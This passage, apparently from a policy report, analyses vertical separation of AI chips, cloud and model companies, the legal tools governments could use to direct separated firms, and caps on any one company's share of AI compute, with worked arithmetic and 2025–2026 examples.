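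Lawmakers could shorten the wait by setting rules in advance. *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025) calls for forward-looking competition policy instead of reliance on cases like Google's. The quickest rule is a ban on entering another layer, which could take effect the day it passed. Congress could also require integrated companies to keep an up-to-date separation plan, with separate accounts and contracts ready to use, as large American banks must plan for their own collapse. That might cut the divestiture period from years to months. Splitting companies only once they cross a danger threshold would be riskier, because regulators might not learn that a company had crossed it until the company was strong enough to resist.

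Interim orders are even faster. In 2019, less than four months after opening a formal investigation, the European Commission ordered Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusivity terms with six customers. That is about one doubling at the current pace of AI progress. Such orders can freeze a merger or a contract, but they rarely break up a company, and they are more useful for preserving independent suppliers than for creating them.

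Splitting up an AI company creates risks during the transition. Engineers moving Gemini to another company's data centres cannot spend that time improving its security, and copying the model to new machines gives thieves more chances to steal it. A company that knows it will lose its data centres in three years also has a reason to train as much as it can, or automate its research, before then. If the leading developer is also the most careful, the distraction helps a less careful rival.

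Lawmakers could discourage companies from rushing deals through by applying the law to every purchase made since the bill's introduction. During the divestiture period, they could put the data centres under an independent manager, who would have to offer outside developers capacity on the same terms as the owner's model team. The owner would keep the sale proceeds but could not use its final years of ownership to speed up its own model development with privileged access to the data centres.

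## How governments could bring separated firms back under one command

Structural separation would change who owns AI companies, but a government can direct companies it does not own. It can order them to serve it first, stop buying from them, forbid them to serve foreigners or refuse them a licence. It can also buy their shares or take them over. If it used these powers to make the separate owners of chips, clouds and models act together, it would bring them back under single control, which is called re-aggregation.

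Whether many companies resist better than a few depends on how many of them the government needs. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing an improper demand. A government that needs only one to obey will succeed about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), while one that needs all five will succeed about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). With a single developer, both chances would be 50 per cent. A leader seeking decisive capability would need all five, because any developer that refused could help courts, legislators or state governments defend themselves. But the calculation assumes that the government has to win over each company separately, and several legal tools let it avoid doing so.

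### Compulsory orders and government contracts

The main US law on compulsory orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. Under the act, an agency can give a contract a priority rating on national defence grounds, and the supplier must then fill that order before others. The supplier must also apply the rating to its own orders for what it needs to fill the contract. A rated order to an independent developer could therefore reach its cloud host, and then the host's chip supplier, even if all three had different owners. The act protects companies that comply from lawsuits by customers whose orders were delayed.

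A developer has some grounds to resist. Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier can reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its usual terms. Anthropic could argue that it does not sell a model without usage limits, though it might lose. An independent cloud company would find it harder to object, because it sells computing capacity. The government could direct that capacity to a more willing developer, leaving the one that refused without it. The act also lets the president allocate facilities, which might include an integrated company's private data centres, but that company would have its own model business to defend.

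The act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, and companies that follow them gain a defence against antitrust claims. It did so in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic. Developers that could not lawfully agree among themselves on the pace of AI research might be able to do so under such an agreement, with officials helping to set the terms.

Governments can use procurement to pressure a company without compelling it. President Trump, for example, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and described a six-month phase-out, according to Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026). An integrated company has more contracts to lose. Microsoft sells agencies office software and cloud services as well as AI, so officials who disliked its AI policy could threaten its other business. A separate model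 company would not face that threat, though each contract might make up a larger share of its income.

### Export controls on a frontier developer

Export controls usually restrict goods, such as chips, that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country. In June 2026 the US government used them against a frontier developer.

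On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's access controls could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so the company shut off both models for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

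The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce regularly sends chip companies such letters about particular buyers in China, but this order covered every foreign national in the world.

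Anthropic and the administration disagree about the reason. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model, one whose safeguards users could bypass, and was under export controls within two hours. Without seeing the order or its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the government responded quickly to a danger or punished a company it was already fighting in court.

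A specialist developer is more exposed to such an order than an integrated company. If a model earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, an 18-day suspension costs its owner $1.8 billion. That is about 5 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that sells nothing else, but about 0.5 per cent for an integrated company with revenue of $365 billion. A year's suspension would cost the specialist all of its revenue and the integrated company a tenth.

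The order had a limited effect on everyone else because it covered two models from one company, and customers could switch to rival developers. But a government could send the same order to five companies almost as quickly as to one. Checking that all five obey is harder, and according to Observer, only two dozen US export control officers are stationed abroad.

Cybersecurity News (2026), a trade outlet, reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the concerns behind the order. If so, Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, owns part of Anthropic and sells rival models, helped trigger a government sanction against Anthropic. Separating cloud from models would remove a host's competitive motive for raising such concerns. An independent host could still report a customer, and should do so in a real emergency.

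In October, Michael defended using export controls again, telling The Information that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited past limits on encryption and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The Cato Institute sees the statement as possible jawboning, in which officials threaten sanctions to extract agreements that are voluntary only in name.

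### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

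Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority the role carried (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

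On 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, but its leaders had already warned companies that late reporting of incidents and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor wants the government to be able to check external auditors' findings and pursue enforcement.

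This arrangement formally gives the government little command, because each company's auditors report to its own board. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). But the signatories make chips, run data centres and train frontier models, and they have agreed to meet regularly on standards. A president can therefore bring together companies from much of the stack even though they have no common owner. The Cato Institute objects that nobody has said which agency judges compliance or what counts as a failure, so officials with discretionary sanctions can decide that later.

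Separation would put more companies in that room, which would make it harder for officials to keep an improper request secret. But a small company that feared an order like the June one might go along with whatever the largest signatories accepted.

### Licences, security agreements and shares

Licences and permits give officials power over individual companies. American developers need no general licence to train a model, but chip exports often require a licence, and data centres need permits and grid connections. If Gemini, Google's cloud and its chip business became separate companies, each would need its own approvals, and officials could speed up one company's approvals and delay another's.

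Under a security agreement, a company accepts conditions in return for government permission, usually for a sale. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, can demand such conditions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. Splitting up the AI stack would give the government more chances to demand conditions like these, because the separated businesses would need buyers, some of them perhaps foreign.

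The US government has also been buying shares directly. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts 40 companies in which the government holds equity. Observer counts 49 deals worth $30.8 billion since January 2025, made by three departments and the Development Finance Corporation, a federal investment agency. The counts aren't directly comparable because one company can make more than one deal and Observer's figure includes quasi-equity, a loose term for instruments such as rights to buy shares later.

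In the best-known case, the government bought 433 million Intel shares in August 2025 and became the company's largest single shareholder. It paid for much of the $8.9 billion purchase with grants that Intel was already due to receive. The Intel terms only weakly support Klaassen's description of the government's purchases as bids for control. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information. Its influence comes more from Intel's hope of future grants and contracts than from its votes.

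A split could make it cheaper for a government to gain influence by buying shares. Suppose an integrated company is worth $900 billion, with a third of that each in chips, cloud and models. A 10 per cent stake costs $90 billion. After a split, the government could buy 10 per cent of the model company alone for $30 billion, and the same stake in all three would still cost $90 billion. But each company would have its own board and other shareholders, and a stake in the model company would give the government no vote on the cloud company's decisions.

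### Direction without ownership in China

China's government can direct companies it does not own outright. Its military-civil fusion policy aims to make commercial technology serve national power, and Observer notes that Xi Jinping chairs the commission that oversees it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work.

Scarce chips give Beijing another form of control. It can approve imports selectively, or allow them only for companies that also buy Chinese chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all said a shortage of advanced chips holds them back. Officials could therefore favor one over another by choosing whose imports to approve. The companies would still have different owners, but all would have a reason to please the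 same officials. The Defense Production Act's allocation authority could give Washington similar power over American chip buyers.

### Nationalisation

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress can authorise a takeover, but the government must then pay the owners fairly under the Constitution. Separate ownership does not prevent a takeover. In December 1917 President Wilson used a wartime statute to take control of the railways, which belonged to hundreds of companies, and a single federal agency ran them until 1920.

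Separation would make nationalising a frontier developer simpler. To take Gemini from today's Google, the government would first have to separate it from Google's data centres and other products, which could take years. After a split, that work would already be done. The price would still be a deterrent, since Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is about a fifth of annual federal spending.

Some proposals for a government-led AI project would leave the companies in private hands. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. It proposed long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Such contracts could bring the stack under one command without nationalising any of it,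 since the government would choose the goals and the companies' owners would keep their shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted the same year that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very uncertain.

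As in *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought worries that a single project would have no capable rivals to check it and no commercial reason to share its best systems. It also argues that a single project would work more closely with the government, because several projects would have to share one president's attention. Lawmakers could require the project to let other companies sell its models, or limit its lobbying, but Forethought considers these protections weaker than competition. Competing companies sell their best models to avoid losing customers, whereas those in power could repeal a rule that requires sharing.

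The main arguments for a single project concern racing and security. With no Western rivals, the project could spend longer on safety. Pooling all Western computing power could also give it a larger lead over China and therefore more time to pause at a dangerous point. Forethought replies that regulation could restrain racing between several projects, that companies sometimes compete to look safer, and that China might respond by centralising too. A bureaucratic single project might also innovate more slowly, and leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

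A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would be a more attractive target. Suppose each of four projects has an independent 10 per cent chance a year of losing a model to thieves. The chance that at least one does is about 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). By this measure, a single project would be safer unless being a more attractive target raised its own risk above 34 per cent. Forethought thinks the government could secure several projects by providing strong protection or requiring it, but admits that its staff are not security experts. Security is the objection most likely to overturn its conclusion. If a stolen model could cause a catastrophe and only one site could be made secure, spreading development across companies would be hard to justify.

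Forethought also lists measures that would limit the leading project without merging any firms. One would require that project to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Another would require a central body to approve the training of significantly more capable models. Requiring approval could slow a race, but it would also let that body choose who led.

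The June 2026 order, issued after Forethought finished the note, supports both sides of its argument. Having several projects did not protect Anthropic from the executive, but it meant that stopping one developer's best models did not stop every developer's. Forethought expects the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than whether there is one project or several.

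### Who decides the terms of a split

The separation law itself would give the state another tool for controlling the companies. The state would have to decide which companies are large enough to split, which uses of a data centre count as cloud computing, who may buy the divested businesses and whether two companies may merge again later. Each of these choices is worth money to the companies, so an official who can make them case by case can ask for something in return for a favourable decision.

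Suppose a company must sell one of its two layers by a deadline that the president can extend by a year at a time. If owning both layers is worth $8 billion a year to the company, five extensions are worth $40 billion. To keep receiving them, the company might give in to major demands, such as dropping its limits on government use of its models. A deadline that nobody could extend would remove this pressure.

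Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal would leave regulators some of this discretion, because they would decide whether one company could own both chips and cloud. Their decision would be worth billions to Google and Amazon. The regulators might also have other business with the companies. Ferguson, for example, heads an agency that enforces competition law and has been investigating AI developers, and he also helps lead a Force that wants those developers' cooperation on other matters.

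Even if a law separated the AI stack, later officials could let the firms recombine through mergers, much as regulators did after the break-up of AT&T. As a safeguard, the seven regional telephone companies created in 1984 had to argue in open court for a federal judge's approval to enter many new lines of business. Congress replaced that system in 1996. By the end of 2006, mergers that regulators allowed had reduced the seven companies to three, one of which had bought AT&T and taken its name.

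### Safeguards against discretion

The most direct protection is to write the rules in advance. A separation statute could set thresholds by total compute, fix the deadline and require an act of Congress for any exemption. It could also bar the separated businesses from merging again without a public court ruling. The Cato Institute wants defined limits on the executive's power to issue orders against particular models. Anthropic has accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

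Published reasons would make abuse easier to detect. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department explain the threat it saw in Anthropic's models, what would remove that threat, and whether other companies' models might face the same treatment. If publishing the details would help attackers, a judge could review them privately and the public could get a summary.

Courts are harder to rely on. Cato argues that a company cannot challenge an order if the government does not have to publish its reasons. The 2018 act also exempts Commerce's export decisions from the law normally used to challenge agency actions, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. Those claims can succeed, as Anthropic's win in California showed, but the appeals court in Washington deferred to the Pentagon in the parallel case.

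Michael's emphasis on speed is a fair objection to slow procedures, since a dangerous model could do damage during a legal dispute. An order that took effect at once but expired after 14 days unless a judge renewed it would meet most of that concern. Under that rule, the June order would have ended by 26 June without a judge's renewal. Measures short of a shutdown would also help. Rasser (2026) calls for such options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. One might be to restrict a single risky function while keeping the rest of the model available.

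Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for military AI, would also protect companies that refuse government requests. Agencies could replace a company that turned down a proper request, so they would have less reason to coerce it.

Government shareholdings need their own limits, such as a preset sale date and a ban on using the stake to influence which customers a company serves. Observer instead argues for more conditions, including a national security officer at each company with authority to stop any shipment. The officer would help prevent smuggling and would answer only to a committee of the company's board, so the government would not gain a direct veto. However, a later administration could try to rewrite the conditions to obtain one.

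### What a split would change

Separation would be most effective against private pressure from officials, who would have to win over several chief executives instead of one and could no longer threaten one part of a conglomerate over the conduct of another.

Separation would make targeted export controls, security agreements, share purchases and nationalisation easier to use, because the companies would be smaller, less diversified and already separate from one another. It would change compulsory orders least, since priority ratings pass between suppliers regardless of who owns the suppliers. Separation is therefore a better defence against a leader who has to act quietly than against one who can use a secret letter or an emergency statute. Restraining the second kind of leader requires limits on the government's own powers, and Congress could add some each time it renews the Defense Production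 Act, most of which expires without renewal.

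## Vertical separation compared with caps on compute share

Structural separation limits how many layers one owner can control, but not how much of a layer that owner can hold. A company that bought every data centre in the world would comply with the separation rules as long as it designed no chips and trained no models. The main alternative is a cap on the share of advanced AI compute that any one owner, or any one user, may hold. A capped company could keep its chips, cloud and models together, but it could not buy up most of the world's advanced AI compute.

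### The arithmetic of a cap

A 20 per cent cap on compute share requires at least five holders, because four could have at most 80 per cent between them. It also limits the HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares, to 2,000. Each share is at most 20, so its square is at most 20 times the share, and the shares add up to 100.

| Cap | Fewest possible holders | Highest possible HHI | Fewest holders that could pass half |
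|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 20% | 5 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 2,500 | 3 |
| 30% | 4 | 2,800 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

A 30 per cent cap is much weaker than a 25 per cent cap, because it would let two companies together hold more than half of all compute. Even a 20 per cent cap would permit a market above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the US agencies' threshold for high concentration.

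A group with more compute than everyone else combined would be hard to check, though there is no sharp change at exactly half. Suppose five companies each hold 20 per cent, and the head of one wants to control more than half. At least two of the other four would have to join. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the plan would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would succeed about 69 per cent of the time.

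Separation does not guarantee any of these numbers. The table shows what each combination of rules would permit if the cap applied to both owners and users.

| | No cap | 20 per cent cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrated firms allowed** | One firm could design the chips, own all the compute and train the leading model | At least five owners, each free to run its own chips, data centres and models |
| **Layers separated** | One cloud company could own all the compute, and one developer could rent all of it | At least five cloud companies, and no developer could rent more than a fifth of all compute |

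Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes a competitive market as one with several rivals in each layer and no company in more than one layer. The bottom right cell is closest to this. In the top right cell, a chief executive planning a power grab would not need an outside host, but the company's rivals would together have four times as much compute as it did. In the bottom left cell, the developer would need a host, but if that host agreed, no other company would have any compute to resist with.

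### Who would already exceed a cap

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 25 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns it. The table compares ownership with use. The ownership column is a share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold. The use column is a share of the 16 million that were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

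| Company | Share owned | Share its frontier developer used |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 17% | No estimate |
| Amazon | 13% | No estimate |
| Meta | 11% | 6% |
| Oracle | 5% | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 3% | 4% |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 11% |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 7% |

Only Google would breach a 20 per cent cap on the share of compute a company owns, and nobody would breach a 30 per cent one. No developer would breach either cap if it applied to the share of compute a developer uses. The estimates are rough, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have used anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. But even 2.5 million would exceed 20 per cent only if the compute running worldwide were at Epoch AI's lowest estimate, 12 million.

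The ownership shares give an HHI of a little over 1,200. A 20 per cent cap would therefore allow much more concentration than existed at the end of 2025, so it would mainly guard against further growth. Ownership is already becoming more concentrated. The five largest American owners raised their combined share from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Ownership and use of compute differ because OpenAI and Anthropic rent it, while Google rents some of its compute to others and uses some for services such as search. Use better indicates what a developer can do today, while ownership indicates how much compute a company could redirect to its own models if it stopped serving customers. A cap meant to prevent decisive capability would need to cover both.

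A cap that applied only to owners of compute would miss the two developers most likely to reach it. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of compute between them and grow a third faster than the world total. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). If so, at least one of them would control more than a quarter.

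Patel has reservations about his forecast, because the two developers would have to pay much more for compute to outbid everyone else, and safety restrictions on releasing their best models could reduce the revenue they need to do it.

### What the law would count

Counting chips would be simple but misleading. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts each one as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure uses peak speed and leaves out memory and networking, so a law that adopted it would encourage companies to buy chips with modest peak speeds and excellent memory. The law would also have to include chips that companies design for themselves. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, and without them its share of compute would fall from 25 per cent to about 5 per cent.

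Compute can mean either hardware or the number of operations used to train a model, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. A cap on training operations would miss a developer that trained a modest model and then ran a million copies of it. A cap on hardware would cover both training and running models, so the owner could not escape it by moving chips from one to the other.

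Regulators would also have to define the market. If they counted only the compute that the five leading developers use, OpenAI's share would be about 28 per cent and Google DeepMind's 26. A 20 per cent cap would then force all five to have equal shares. If one of them closed, the other four would each have 25 per cent and immediately exceed the cap. Counting all AI compute avoids this problem, but it includes computers that choose advertisements and have little to do with frontier models.

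Which companies exceed a cap depends on whether it applies to national or global compute. The United States controls about 75 per cent of global AI compute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Google's share of the US total would be about 33 per cent and Microsoft's about 23. Both would breach a 20 per cent national cap, and Google would also breach a 30 per cent one. A national cap would be stricter on American companies and easier for Congress to enforce, while a global cap would loosen whenever other countries built more data centres.

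A company could also exceed the limit without buying anything if a rival shut down, so the law would need a grace period and a choice of remedies, such as selling data centres or pausing purchases. Pausing works quickly when the market is growing fast. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again while Google bought nothing, Google's share would fall from 25 per cent to 20 in less than three months. In a market growing by 10 per cent a year, the same fall would take more than two years.

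That is far faster than dividing a company, but it would work only if other buyers took the chips Google gave up, including its TPUs, which Google has begun to sell.

### Precedents and proposals

Governments have capped ownership shares in other industries. From 1994 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, barred any mobile company from holding more than 45 of the roughly 180 megahertz of mobile spectrum in one area, or about a quarter. It generally treated a stake of 20 per cent or more in another licence holder as ownership. Amazon's stake of about 9 per cent in Anthropic would not count under that test. The commission raised the limit in 2001 and abolished it at the start of 2003, preferring to review deals one by one.

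A counting rule can weaken a cap, as it did in American television. In 2004 Congress barred any owner from holding stations that reached more than 39 per cent of households. The Federal Communications Commission counted only half the households that a UHF station reached, a practice that dated from when UHF signals were weaker. An owner with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 per cent of households.

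Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to cap shares of AI compute. The survey *LLM Harms* (2025) says antitrust scholars have called for compute quotas modelled on spectrum caps, but the two works it cites for this are about spatial inequality and medical decision-making.

The proposals that do exist set other kinds of limit:

- An absolute cap on training. *Keep the Future Human* would set a hard limit on the computation that goes into a model, and another on how fast an AI system can run. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban systems above a fixed threshold worldwide.
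- Tradable allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would give companies a reason to do the same work with fewer operations. Its aim is efficiency, and trading would not by itself stop a rich developer from buying a large share of the allowances.
- A limit on the size of computing clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) examines chips built so that only a limited number can work together at high speed.
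- A limit on shareholdings. In a reply to *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, a reader suggests diluting the stakes of early investors in AI companies so that a few people do not hold most of the votes.

An absolute cap on compute per model holds back the leader and lets followers catch up, but it would permit one company to own every chip as long as each of its models stayed below the cap. A share cap does not limit capability, since a company held to 20 per cent of total compute can use more as the total grows.

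### Ways round a cap

Leasing is the easiest way round a cap on how much compute a company owns. A developer could rent from five cloud companies and use most of the world's compute without owning any. A cap on how much compute a developer uses could miss what its partners run for it. For example, Microsoft sells OpenAI's models from its own cloud, and Epoch AI estimates that including this would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent, with 50 per cent as an upper bound. A 25 per cent increase would take OpenAI's share from 11 per cent to about 14.

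A company could also put data centres into affiliates or joint ventures. Meta will use its Hyperion site, for instance, but outside investors will own part of it. Lawmakers could address this by attributing each chip to whoever has the right to decide what it computes, and to any company that can direct that user through shares or contract terms. They would have to look beyond formal control, because a supplier can also influence a developer through the financing and purchase commitments common in the industry.

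Foreign sites are a smaller problem if a cap counts a company's data centres wherever they are. Foreign companies and hidden buyers are harder for the law to reach. Epoch AI's figures for China exclude smuggled chips. Smugglers may have taken about 140,000 chips there in 2024, which would have been about 2 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of that year if they were all H100s.

Developers can get around limits on cluster size by splitting a training run among several sites, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns, but this would not get around a share cap that counted all of a company's sites. Regulators would need sales records from chipmakers and usage records from clouds to calculate that total. Public information is too imprecise to distinguish a company just under a cap from one just over it. Epoch AI, for example, relies partly on analysts' estimates to divide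 Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers.

Better algorithms are the most serious way around a cap on compute share, because a developer would not need to hide any hardware. Suppose five developers each have 20 per cent of compute, but one has algorithms four times as efficient as the others'. Its chips would do as much work as those of its four rivals combined, so it would have half of the effective compute. If its algorithms were ten times as efficient, it would have about 71 per cent.

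*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that algorithmic progress may greatly reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires. A regulator could lower the cap for a developer with a large efficiency lead, but it would need inspectors inside the company to detect that lead.

Compute is still easier to regulate than algorithms because governments can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on research by Sastry and colleagues to argue that the same properties make compute easy for states and companies to monopolise. Officials who could measure every company's share could use that information to favour one company, unless the law fixed the limits in advance.

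### What a cap would cost

A 20 per cent cap on use would not make today's training runs smaller. It would have allowed a developer about 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost twice as many as OpenAI used for all purposes. But if a developer would later have grown to, say, a 35 per cent share, the cap would cut its compute by 43 per cent. Under the power law that Goldstein and Salib use, its model would perform only about 5 per cent worse, but the developer would also have fewer chips for experiments and for customers.

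Customers might notice the loss more than researchers would. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a megawatt of compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. If a cap moved a gigawatt from Anthropic to a company that earned $15 million per megawatt, their combined revenue would fall by up to $35 billion a year. Part of that difference comes from Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which might shrink if they had more compute. A cap would also spread the fixed cost of a frontier model over fewer customers.

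National security is the harder objection to caps. *AI Cap-and-Trade* sets out the argument that if reaching AGI takes an enormous amount of compute, a country that restricts growth could endanger itself. But a share cap would not reduce a country's total compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so one American company at a 20 per cent global cap would have almost four times as much as all of them together.

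But China's government could pool its companies' compute, while a strict cap would forbid the American government from doing the same. The cap would therefore protect against a single Western project but give up the longer lead that Forethought thinks pooled Western compute might bring. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues instead that letting large incumbents entrench themselves could stifle innovation and put the United States at a long-term disadvantage against China.

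Lawmakers might exempt a government project from the cap to pool compute in an emergency. That project would then be the only one allowed to pass the limit, which is the outcome the cap was meant to prevent. In the debate over absolute caps, a commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* objects to a similar exemption for one multinational consortium, arguing that nobody knows how to build such AI safely, whoever is in charge. An exemption that required a legislative vote and expired after a few months would be less dangerous, though a leader with an overwhelming advantage might ignore the expiry date.

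### Sharing capability instead

Two other tools give rivals access to a capability without dividing the computers. One, proposed by Forethought, is to let several independent bodies use a withheld model. This would need little compute, and regulators could withdraw access from a body that misused the model.

Open release goes much further, because anyone with suitable computers can use the model's weights, and no company or official can later cut them off. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends competing open-source, public and private ways of providing AI as a check on concentrated power. According to Patel, anyone who rents a rack of Nvidia chips can download the weights of Kimi, an open Chinese model, and profitably sell access to it.

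The number of copies of a model that a company can run still depends on compute. Suppose everyone has the same open model, but one company holds 80 per cent of the chips. It can run four copies for every one that everybody else combined can run. Capping its share at 20 per cent would reverse that ratio. Open release would therefore do more to prevent decisive capability if a compute cap were also in force. Akimitsu cites research by Widder and colleagues which found that talk of open models obscures concentration in the computing infrastructure behind them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* finds that efforts to share AI fall furthest short on compute. One option it discusses is to let many participants train a common model on their own computers.

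Unlike caps and separation, open release also gives the model to attackers, who can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A law could reduce this danger by delaying release until defenders had repaired the flaws the model could find. A longer delay would protect better against attackers but extend the developer's exclusive access. If AI research sped up enough for a six-month lead to become decisive, a model released after six months would come too late to check its developer's power.
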